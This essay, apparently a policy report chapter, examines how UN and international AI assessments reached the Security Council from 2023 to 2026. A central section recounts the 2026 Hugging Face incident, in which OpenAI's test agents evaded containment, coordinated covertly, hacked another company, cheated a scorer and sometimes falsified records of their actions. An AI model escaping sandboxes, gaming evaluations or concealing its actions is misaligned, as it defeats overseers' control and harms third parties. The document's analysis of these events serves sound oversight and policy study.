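No body in the table has a standing duty to report to the Council (last row), so such a duty cannot explain why the Council has acted on some assessments and ignored others. Like the WHO, the AI bodies can reach the Council only when others raise their findings or invite them to speak.

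The difference in warning systems matters more. The Panel describes itself in its FAQ as an "early-warning system", but neither the FAQ nor the resolution contains any counterpart to the WHO's legal criteria or its recommendations to governments. The Panel's members can publish a brief on any non-military subject, and governments can ignore it without consequences. Governments must notify the WHO of a dangerous outbreak, but no country or company has to tell either AI body about a dangerous model.

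### Evidence that companies hold

Neither body tests models itself. The Assembly asked the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to synthesise "existing research", which is also what Bengio and colleagues do. Climate scientists can draw on weather stations and satellites in many countries, but the makers of an AI system know far more about it than anyone else. Private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025, according to the Panel. They largely design the safety tests for their own models, decide what level of risk would make them hold a model back, and choose most of the test results that government experts see. The law requires some disclosure, and in the EU the makers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents. The Panel's members wrote that assurance otherwise depends largely on the developers' goodwill.

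Outsiders can check some of this, as MSF did with the WHO's view of Ebola in 2014. Independent groups such as Epoch AI and METR measure publicly available models, and the Panel took its main charts of progress from these groups. They cannot measure models that companies keep private.

The Panel's example shows the difficulty. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. One such flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Most governments could not try the model, and the Panel's sources on it include Anthropic's own reports and an account from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Its account is a useful partial check because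 its engineers had to judge the bugs real enough to repair, but it covers only one of the model's abilities and comes from a company that was using the model.

Unlike viruses, AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently, so test results could mislead even researchers with full access. Researchers can look for signs of deception inside a model, for instance by training a program to read its internal activity, but companies that keep their models closed rarely give them the access to do this.

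The AI Safety Report invited comments on its draft from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others. This involved the trade-off that Cash and colleagues described, because company reviewers can correct errors that nobody else would notice but have an interest in how the text describes their products. The report's writers were free to reject the comments.

### Findings that age within months

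Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. By the end of 2026, agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. "Reliably" and "often" are different standards, so the two figures do not give an exact rate of growth. Still, a delegate who quoted the half-hour figure in December 2026 would badly mislead the Council.

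The Panel cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. If that continued, then by a third edition in February 2027, 14 months after the December 2025 cut-off, systems could complete such tasks four to eleven times as long. Six years, about the length of an IPCC cycle, would contain ten to eighteen doublings, so a review on that schedule could not describe the systems in use when it came out.

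Findings such as the shares of computing power held by the United States and China, or the neglect of most languages, are unlikely to change much in a year. Statements about what AI cannot do go out of date fastest, including the 2026 edition's reassurance that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. That judgement was about the systems of late 2025, so anyone citing it later needs to give the date. The same edition's warnings that capabilities were improving and tests becoming less reliable have held up much better.

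Shorter updates and briefs reduce the delay but receive less checking. The IPCC gives reviewers at least 16 weeks over two drafts, about as long as the UN AI Panel took from its first meeting to publication. The panel's members called the result preliminary and promised to revise it during the year.

### One body or two

The two bodies could divide the work. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report partly to complement the UN AI Panel, which has to cover AI's opportunities and social effects as well as its dangers. The AI Safety Report also has no rule against military subjects, so it could assess the same danger from both criminals and armed forces. The Panel's members believe they must leave out military subjects, and they have excluded even the misuse of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military.

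The two bodies also have different claims to legitimacy. The Panel has the votes of 117 states and includes people from all five permanent members of the Council, whereas neither Russia nor the United States took part in the latest AI Safety Report. Either body could disappear. The Panel depends on donations because the Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it within existing resources. Its donors so far are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027. The AI Safety Report relies heavily on the British government. Given what happened to the WHO's budget when the United States left, having a second body has some value.

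The argument against treating the two assessments as independent is that they share people and sources. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the Panel. Panel members Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir were senior advisers to the 2026 report, and another member, Balaraman Ravindran, is a listed author. The Panel cites that edition for several claims, including the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. A diplomat who found the same warning in both documents could mistake it for independent confirmation, when the Panel had partly relied on the report.

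In its FAQ, the Panel responds to the charge of duplication by contrasting its work with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". That does not fairly describe the other assessment, a yearly report then in its second edition. Both groups also cover the most capable systems, since the Panel's members wrote about cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control too. Two reviews of the same research take up the time of a small number of specialists, and of governments that have few people able to read either. Adding a second body has not brought in the United States, which declined to back the yearly report and voted against the Panel.

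Having two texts also gives governments a choice of wording. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July, the Panel's members wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people grant them more autonomy. The statements are compatible, because the first describes the systems of 2025 and the second describes a trend. But a delegate could quote the February text to play down the danger or the July text to urge the Council to act, and could cite Bengio as the authority in either case.

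## The UN AI Panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident and its critics

On 21 September 2026 the UN AI Panel issued a thematic brief, its first warning about a particular event. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. No AI body has come closer to a WHO emergency declaration. But the panel had no legal criteria to apply, its mandate kept it from prescribing measures, and it relied heavily on what the two companies had disclosed.

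### The break-in

OpenAI was training and testing several models on cybersecurity tasks, and meant to keep most of the agents cut off from the internet and from one another. Between May and July the agents got round these restrictions, exchanged messages and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents were on an unauthorised message board from 7 to 13 July. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

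Most of the agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most agents had already obtained an answer by cheating but had wrongly concluded that the scoring program would reject it. Many kept attacking Hugging Face to find a way to satisfy the scorer, but the break-in did not improve their scores.

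The intrusion also did limited damage. According to Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software, and the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to such tests. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity three days later, and on 20 July the company realised its own agents were responsible.

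### The Panel's reading

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI define loss of control as a situation in which people cannot "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long regarded as a route to losing control of an AI system. The system has a misaligned goal, it is capable enough to act on that goal, and its surroundings leave it free to do so. He said that all three had come together that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory".

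A misaligned goal is one that conflicts with what people intended. The members explain how training can produce one, partly through reward hacking. Developers train a model by giving it a score, called a reward, for completing tasks, and the model may learn to get the score without doing the task. In OpenAI's example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. In reward tampering, a related problem, the system interferes with the scoring itself.

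The members' "default interpretation" was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities. Their graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, safeguards that work today may fail once agents can understand them and plan around them.

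The panel's members did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but they refused to treat this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will remain controllable. They made no recommendations. They reviewed how aviation, nuclear power, medicine and cybersecurity manage danger, for example by reporting incidents and commissioning independent scrutiny. A UN News story, reprinted by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), nevertheless presented the review as a call for action.

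Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on how one reads the definition. In ordinary English, people who "cannot direct, constrain or stop" a system can do none of the three, and OpenAI did stop its agents once it noticed them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026), the agents' parameters, the numbers that make up a model, never left OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down there. But it had failed to constrain them for weeks, and a shutdown only after another company has been hacked is hardly reliable. The press release's headline claims only that "key risk factors" came together, and the evidence supports that.

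Bengio is partly right to contrast the incident with a laboratory. The agents were being tested, with weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses for its public products, but the company they attacked was real and had no part in the experiment. This makes the incident better evidence than the staged tests behind much of the Panel's July report.

### Who checked the evidence

The members relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research on misaligned agents, and an outside investigation by METR, which measures AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and took no payment. They stated that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

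The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but not how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, or whether OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs were adequate. Greenblatt adds that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not try to confirm its claims. They had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from a single week, although agents had used such message boards since May. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the investigators could not read everything and had an OpenAI model do much of the analysis. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. They received much fuller data only towards the end, and it greatly changed their understanding.

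The checking was therefore uneven across the Panel's three conditions.

| Condition | Main evidence | Check from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned goal | Agents' transcripts; OpenAI's analysis of its training runs | Wijk and colleagues studied the transcripts; the training analysis was outside their remit |
| The capability to pursue it | The intrusion | Hugging Face disclosed it before OpenAI knew of its own part |
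| An environment that allowed it | OpenAI's account of weaker safeguards and missed signals | CrowdStrike, a security firm, advised OpenAI; Wijk and colleagues had no remit to assess safeguards |

The third row is weaker than it should be, because OpenAI, the company at fault, supplied most of the evidence. Its admissions are fairly credible, since it had an interest in playing down its mistakes. Its explanation that habits learned in training carried over into the tests calls for more caution, because nobody outside the company has examined the training data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* also matched the incident to known indicators of loss of control, but it drew on OpenAI's account of the model's behaviour, so it is not independent confirmation.

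The Panel published its brief 26 days after OpenAI and the outside investigators released their reports. It issued the text as an "advance unedited version", meaning that UN editors had not yet gone through it, so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's high-level week, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026). The Security Council met on AI two days later. The haste shows in small errors, such as the press release printing part of one member's quotation twice, but the label does not indicate how much scientific review the text had. The Panel has promised to post updated versions and keep the earlier ones available.

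### Misalignment or negligence

The sharpest criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) of Umeå University in Sweden. Their paper, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objects first to the choice of case. They argue that by starting with this incident, the Panel's members presumed the problem was specific to agents, when it may have been a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. The brief also came out before any of those the Panel had announced in July. Still, an early-warning body has good reason to respond to events, and the members presented the incident as evidence of "one possible route" to loss of control. Recorded Future also calls the incident a control failure and notes that the agents' techniques were mostly familiar from human attacks. But it adds that this was the first known case of a model apparently carrying out a whole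 cyberattack independently.

The second objection concerns framing. Tucker and colleagues contend that the system did what its makers built it to do. OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical route. The 198 unsolved tasks support this account, and OpenAI itself lists the lack of a safe way to give up among the causes. But the account also comes close to describing misalignment, because OpenAI wanted to measure hacking skill and its training had produced agents that looked for ways to cheat the measurement.

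The evidence of negligence is strong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. According to Jackson and Ford, a second team found signs of the activity on 27 June, and an outage on 4 July led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI cleared the message board while making repairs, then resumed the tests. The company says the leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, describes the same record as a failure to act on several warnings.

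There is evidence of misalignment even if none of this is excused. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment and unauthorised messages between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Days after the company closed known weaknesses and cleared the board, agents had a new one. Better security would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not have removed the tendency to cheat. Agents that gave up on impossible tasks would have done no harm in the same poorly secured environment.

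The members' three conditions allow for both explanations, since OpenAI's lapses helped create the environment described in the third. Their "default interpretation" puts the security lapses first. Tucker and colleagues are therefore unfair to accuse the members of shifting blame onto the model, but they are right about the emphasis. They say the members acknowledge that managing the risk takes several layers, but then write mainly about alignment, technical controls and the agents' behaviour.

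The critics' complaint about language is better founded. The brief includes a disclaimer that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, which results from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Elsewhere, the panel members write that some agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the good of the group. The investigators observed that some agents deliberately ended their runs to send others information about the scoring program. UN News repeated the idea of sacrifice without the disclaimer. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, had already criticised such language in an article about a popular podcaster who described the agents as a series of "AI civilisations".

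Tucker and colleagues go further and argue that an agent's written reasoning shows only what text is plausible given its training data and context, so nobody should infer intentions from it. If they are right, the claim that agents "knowingly" broke safety instructions is too strong. The transcripts would still be useful, though. After agents had broken into several Hugging Face servers, but before the larger intrusion of the following days, one of them wrote that using a leaked credential against the company was "arguably unauthorized". A person or program reading its reasoning then could have raised an alarm and limited the attack.

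The charge of concealment also needs qualifying. Greenblatt reports that agents deliberately falsified the record of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts, but that the examples found were easy-to-notice trials. The agents were mostly trying to get cheating past an automated scorer and "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The Panel's web page describes agents that cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, which is closer to this finding than the press release's general warning that agents may conceal their actions.

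### Liability as the remedy

Tucker and colleagues read the brief as a case for technical fixes. They would rather hold companies liable for what their systems do. They think liability for corporate misbehaviour is reason enough to act, so governments need not rely on contested predictions of catastrophe.

The members did discuss liability. They called it an established way to place the costs of unsafe activity on those responsible, and considered how insurers might encourage care. They also listed difficulties, such as proving causation, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for a single firm to cover. The first two look manageable in this case, because OpenAI has published a timeline of the warnings its staff received. The third does not arise, because the known loss is five datasets. But damages for so small a loss would give a company of OpenAI's size little reason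 to change, and the members were worried about far larger losses. Constantin notes that existing European rules may not cover the model that OpenAI blames, which the company never released.

### The Panel's own independence

The last of the four objections is that the Panel is opaque. Before the brief, Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues had already argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the July report left open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Governments are partly to blame. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution that did not settle how the Panel would make its rules of procedure. In the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

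The lack of UN review protects the panel's members from UN officials, but the press release for the brief does not explain how they choose a case or settle disagreements.

Four days after the brief, Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses, and reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The allegation is serious because the Panel's credibility depends on its independence. It does not show that money influenced the brief, in which the members criticised OpenAI's security. But if, as Tucker and colleagues suspect, stories of uncontrollable agents help companies advertise how powerful their models are, even a critical brief could serve the interests of the companies' investors.

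According to available reports, the Panel had not publicly replied to Tucker and colleagues by early December. Salvaggio (2026) had already complained in July, in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, that the preliminary report defined AI in a way that left people out. The September disclaimer about corporate choices answers that complaint, whether or not the members intended it to.

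### A matter of collective security?

The members suggested that AI safety "may be becoming a matter of collective security", and no longer only a question of how companies are run. In UN usage, collective security means that states treat a threat to one as a concern of all and respond together. The members argued that a local failure could spread across companies and countries, and that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. These are good reasons for governments to share information, as they do about outbreaks. The reasons resemble the WHO's test of whether a disease puts other states at risk, which requires no judgement about conflict.

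The incident only partly supports even this much. The agents crossed from one American company to another, and there are no reports that they harmed a government's systems or that any state accused another. Linking such an incident to international peace would require showing that agents could damage something a state depends on, and that the state might respond in a way that endangers others.

One can imagine how that might happen. Four days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were responsible. If the victim had been the power grid of a country on bad terms with the United States, its government might have spent those days planning a response to an attack that nobody had ordered. This is conjecture, and too few such incidents have occurred for anyone to study the question as researchers have studied drought and civil war. The Panel is also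 poorly placed to pursue it, because its mandate excludes military AI.

The members' wording was suitably tentative. Xinhua, the state news agency of China, a permanent member of the Council, reported the line the same day. It kept "may be becoming" but left out the press release's statement that the brief "suggests" this.

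## How the Security Council has used AI assessments, 2023 to 2026

On 23 September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN AI Panel, described the Hugging Face incident to the Security Council, two days after the panel issued its brief on it. The Council had already held formal meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024 and September 2025. The country holding the monthly presidency organised each of these earlier meetings and chose the experts, so what members heard about AI depended a good deal on which country held the presidency.

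### Experts of the president's choosing

The United Kingdom organised the Council's first meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023. Secretary-General Guterres warned that AI could be a "defining moment" for hate speech and disinformation, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. The outside experts were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Both spoke for themselves, because governments did not ask for an international review of AI until the Bletchley summit four months later. Clark argued that governments should not leave AI to companies and needed ways of testing it. Zeng suggested that the Council consider a working group on AI. The Associated Press reported that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, doubted that anyone knew enough about the risks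 to call AI a source of instability and wanted specialists to discuss it first.

The United States chaired the second meeting on 19 December 2024, seven months after Bengio's interim AI Safety Report came out. It invited two scientists who had not written the report. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named them as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. LeCun had often dismissed the fear that AI would escape human control. Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, told members that AI could threaten international peace and security. In his examples in VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good*, the danger comes from people using AI, either hackers whose attacks become harder to trace or repressive governments that watch journalists.

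A Council president organising a meeting on Ebola could hardly ignore the WHO. No AI body has that standing, so a president organising a meeting on AI can choose a reassuring scientist or an alarming one.

### The AI Safety Report in the chamber

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the third meeting, on 24 September 2025, and Bengio spoke by video link. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had listed Bengio as a Montreal professor and co-president of LawZero, a non-profit he had launched to develop safer AI. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), he introduced the AI Safety Report as the work of more than 100 independent experts and highlighted three of the risks it covers: concentration of power, malicious use, and misalignment, which at its extreme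 could become loss of control.

Bengio adapted the first of these to his audience. The January 2025 edition had treated market concentration mainly as a risk that many organisations would depend on a few AI systems and fail together if one had a flaw. He told the Council that advanced AI could tip the balance in favour of a few companies or countries and allow a disproportionate concentration of military power. This security claim is much closer to the Council's business, but he added it to the report's finding, as Margaret Chan had done with Ebola.

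Bengio was more careful about loss of control. He used the words "I believe" when he raised the possibility of AI operating irreversibly outside anyone's control, and asked members to plan for it even if the probability was small. He then turned to his own remedies, including LawZero's research, technology for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other, and the international "red lines" that he and more than 200 others had endorsed that week. He closed by returning to the report's conclusions. The report makes no policy recommendations, but a delegate who had not read it could not easily have told its conclusions from Bengio's opinions. The United Nations' official summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, makes them even harder to tell apart, because it mentions risks "in the report" without naming the report and follows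 them directly with Bengio's call for government oversight.

David Lammy, the British deputy prime minister, named the AI Safety Report. Lee quoted the scientist Geoffrey Hinton and warned of a dystopian future if AI escaped human control. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, returned to Bengio's remarks on transparency and trust between countries. She wanted the Secretary-General to brief the Council regularly on AI and said its members must be prepared to respond. Somalia's president asked the Council to support regular monitoring and assessment of AI threats.

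Much of the debate had little to do with the report. Pakistan's defence minister said that his country's recent conflict with India was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous munitions against another. Sierra Leone's foreign minister feared that a few countries and companies would hold power over everyone else. Russia's representative, citing the International Monetary Fund on jobs, argued that a wider digital divide could lead to new conflicts.

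The American delegate "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, and listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the dangers to progress. He was disputing the hazard itself, which Russia, India and China had not done when they opposed the climate draft in 2021. Governments do not approve the AI Safety Report, so his statement did not contradict anything the United States had signed. His position differed from Blinken's nine months earlier, and the change of president in between explains this better than any new evidence.

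Late that year, four Council members issued a joint statement on AI and international peace and security, according to Pytlak's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The statement committed only those four members.

### France invites the companies

France, which held the presidency in September 2026, organised the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired the meeting and later explained his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), an article for the journal Le Grand Continent. He wrote that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused serious accidents that summer, although both companies had promised to secure them better, and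 that France therefore judged the risk grave enough for the Council. He added that it would be naive to assume governments knew of every incident.

Some of Barrot's details are imprecise. He wrote that Claude models had tried to spread malicious code under false identities although they were not supposed to have internet access. This seems to combine Anthropic's own incidents with a separate British test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that a Claude model had created fake accounts during that test, but internet access was enabled. Barrot also wrote of "summoning" the company heads, but the Council can only invite private citizens to speak.

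France argued that AI was the Council's business because it could be misused. AI makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. This was a shrewd argument, because the Council had already treated the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a general threat in resolution 1540. But the accidents that prompted the meeting were failures to control AI agents, and nobody had used those agents in an attack. The biological part of the argument also depended on how far AI would help people outside governments make such weapons, which the Panel's members had left open in July. The evidence on cyberattacks was much better.

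On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. This was closer to the Council's concerns than the Hugging Face break-in, which had involved two companies. But Australia is an American ally and announced the breach at a press conference in New York, so the case gives little idea of how a hostile government would react.

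### Four briefings

Bengio spoke alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was in the chamber, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, who joined by video. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he named catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control as threats, the same three he had taken from the AI Safety Report a year earlier. This time he also described an event, saying that agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human".

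Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Bengio himself raised the common suspicion that the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt. He answered that independent experts had validated the behaviour. His answer is fair for the agents' conduct, the part of the incident that outsiders had studied. The companies had also said that they would slow down if they could but that competition forced them to hurry, and Bengio told the Council that they "can" slow down.

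According to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Bengio called the dangers "real and imminent" and spoke of "an unprecedented threat" facing the Council. Two days earlier, the Panel's members had been more reserved, giving no estimate of timing and only a tentative line about collective security. "Imminent" is reasonable for cyberattacks by agents, which had already taken place, but harder to justify for the concentration of power or a lasting loss of control. Ambassadors had no reason to think he meant only the cyberattacks.

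The company heads largely agreed with him about the danger. Amodei told members that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity, and singled out biological weapons and loss of control. Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people could keep them aligned, monitored and safe. All four briefers wanted some common way to report or disclose incidents.

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of what Bengio knew about the summer's accidents came from the other men's companies, which also stood to gain or lose from the rules under discussion. On Ebola, by contrast, the Council had heard from an MSF health worker whose knowledge of the epidemic did not come from the WHO.

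Delangue, whose company was the victim, differed from the others in tone. He warned against fear-based narratives and against describing AI in human terms, which Tucker and colleagues had also complained about in the Panel's brief. He thought the biggest risk was an unequal distribution of powerful AI between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted companies to be required to share the full records of what their agents did, and he favoured wider use of open-source tools. Wider use of those tools would suit Hugging Face, whose business is hosting open models, but the records would also give outsiders evidence that the Panel lacks.

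### What the members replied

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress in AI was no reason to pause, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (Shang and Tan, 2026). He also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". In February the United States had urged the UN to return to core missions such as peace and security, and France had now brought AI to the Security Council, which is responsible for that mission. Kratsios objected to where the discussion might lead, and the reported parts of his speech do not repeat the 2025 sneer at existential risks.

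Washington was open to some cooperation. The Center on International Cooperation describes "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" as one of the developments around that week's meetings. If the two countries with almost all the leading models prefer to handle incidents between themselves, the American objection to the Council is more about the forum and the rules than about the danger.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that he also warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted technology companies to submit to public oversight. China had questioned the Council's competence over climate change and COVID-19, but Xinhua's accounts of the AI meeting contain no similar objection. This need not mean China had changed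 its view of the Council's powers, since it has its own proposals for governing AI worldwide and a public meeting that produces no text does not commit it to anything.

Russia's deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks required, first of all, human control over AI, that each state should decide on such controls for itself, and that any dialogue should be inclusive, consensual and between governments. The last condition would leave little room for a panel whose members take no instructions from governments, although Russia had voted for the panel. The British foreign secretary, Miliband, argued that countries would enjoy AI's benefits only with proper regulation, and asked for more openness from companies and better protection against accidents.

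Among the elected members, Liberia argued most strongly for a Council role. Its ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, said that members could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence, and that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". He also warned against regulating too much or too little. The quotation warrants some caution because its source, The News International, also names speakers whom Xinhua does not list.

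Press reports are not complete enough to count who cited the Panel. Besides Bengio, The News International describes only Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on digital technology, as mentioning it, and he does not represent a government. Ministers may have cited the Panel in passages that reporters left out. Xinhua mentions no agreed text, and the Council is not known to have adopted a resolution or presidential statement devoted to AI by early December 2026. Barrot nonetheless called the meeting the first step in an "irreversible" international effort to regulate AI.

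### Bengio's call for licensing

Stanciuc's article also reports that Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI, which would require companies to get a government's permission before building or releasing the most advanced models. That is a policy prescription in the ordinary sense, but the Panel is supposed to be non-prescriptive.

Bengio's defenders have a good argument on the rules, because the Assembly attached that condition to the Panel's annual summary report and Panel members serve in a personal capacity. The members had also kept recommendations out of the September brief, and Bengio had supported licensing before the Panel existed. Diplomats who hear that a danger is imminent will ask what they should do about it. An expert who refused to answer would be less useful to them, or less salient, in the terms used by Cash and colleagues.

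But Bengio's audience knew him as the Panel's co-chair, and its 40 members had not voted on the proposal. Neither Xinhua nor Stanciuc reports that he distinguished his own views from the Panel's, though journalists often drop such remarks. Rajendra Pachauri faced the same difficulty as chair of the IPCC in 2009, over a proposed limit on carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. He told a reporter that as chair he could take no position, but that he personally supported it. The distinction matters more for AI because Bengio also chairs the AI Safety Report. A government that distrusts his politics can use them to dismiss both assessments, and the United States had already accused the Panel of overreach.

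Bengio's request for agreements to promote AI that is "safe by design" raises a smaller problem, because his non-profit, LawZero, works on such AI. He would not profit as an investor would, but LawZero could benefit from funding that the agreements might bring.

### Where members find it easier to agree

On 2 September, three weeks before the French meeting, members held an informal interactive dialogue, which leaves no official record, on practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflicts. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* describes such uses as a less contested starting point than military AI, which the permanent members developing it will resist regulating. In 2021 the Council had already recognised technology as a potential "force multiplier" for UN peacekeeping. The Council can support such uses without finding that AI itself is dangerous, so it needs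 little from the AI Safety Report or the Panel for this work.

AI also came before the Council through its work on terrorism. On 11 September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks on the United States, members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report on that meeting, says that the talks had been tense, partly over new language on technology. The Council has had an agreed policy on terrorists since 2001, which also applies to those who use AI, so delegations can agree that militants should not have better drones without accepting any theory about loss of control of AI.

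The next public meeting, on 24 November, was about conflict resolution in a time of AI and drones. Guterres told members that they had a special duty to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace, and that "killer robots" must have no place in the future. *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report on Global Issues, states that the Council's new informal expert group on technology, peace and security had first met six days earlier. The group resembles the one on climate that Germany and others set up in 2020, and was formed more than three years after Zeng's suggestion. It is the most lasting result of the Council's interest in AI so far. If it concentrates on weapons and targeting, as the November meeting did, the Panel cannot help it, because the Assembly barred the Panel from military subjects.

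The Center on International Cooperation defends the debates even when they produce no text. It argues that when states keep repeating a phrase such as "meaningful human control" in the Council and elsewhere, they help to build customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The argument is stronger for weapons, where the phrase is well established, than for the risks Bengio described, because the most powerful AI state has said it wants no global governance of them.

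### Did the assessments influence anyone?

| Formal meeting | Chair | Outside experts | Latest assessment available |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | Clark, Zeng | None |
| December 2024 | United States | LeCun, Li | Interim AI Safety Report, May 2024 |
| September 2025 | South Korea | Bengio; Yejin Choi of Stanford | First full AI Safety Report, January 2025 |
| September 2026 | France | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue | The Panel's brief, two days old |

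The Security Council has had no text on AI in which to cite an assessment, so any citations have been in speeches. The clearest reference from a Council government was Lammy's in 2025, but the UK had commissioned the AI Safety Report and was proud of it.

The Panel's brief probably did not cause the 2026 meeting, because France could hardly have arranged a ministerial session with the heads of three companies in the two days after publication. The Panel's members had timed the brief for that week, so there is clearer evidence that the diplomatic calendar influenced the assessment than the reverse. The Panel's July report came early enough to have prompted the meeting, but Barrot gave the accidents as France's reason. Similarly, the violence in Monrovia had mattered more than the WHO's declaration, though in the 2026 case the companies themselves disclosed most of what France knew.

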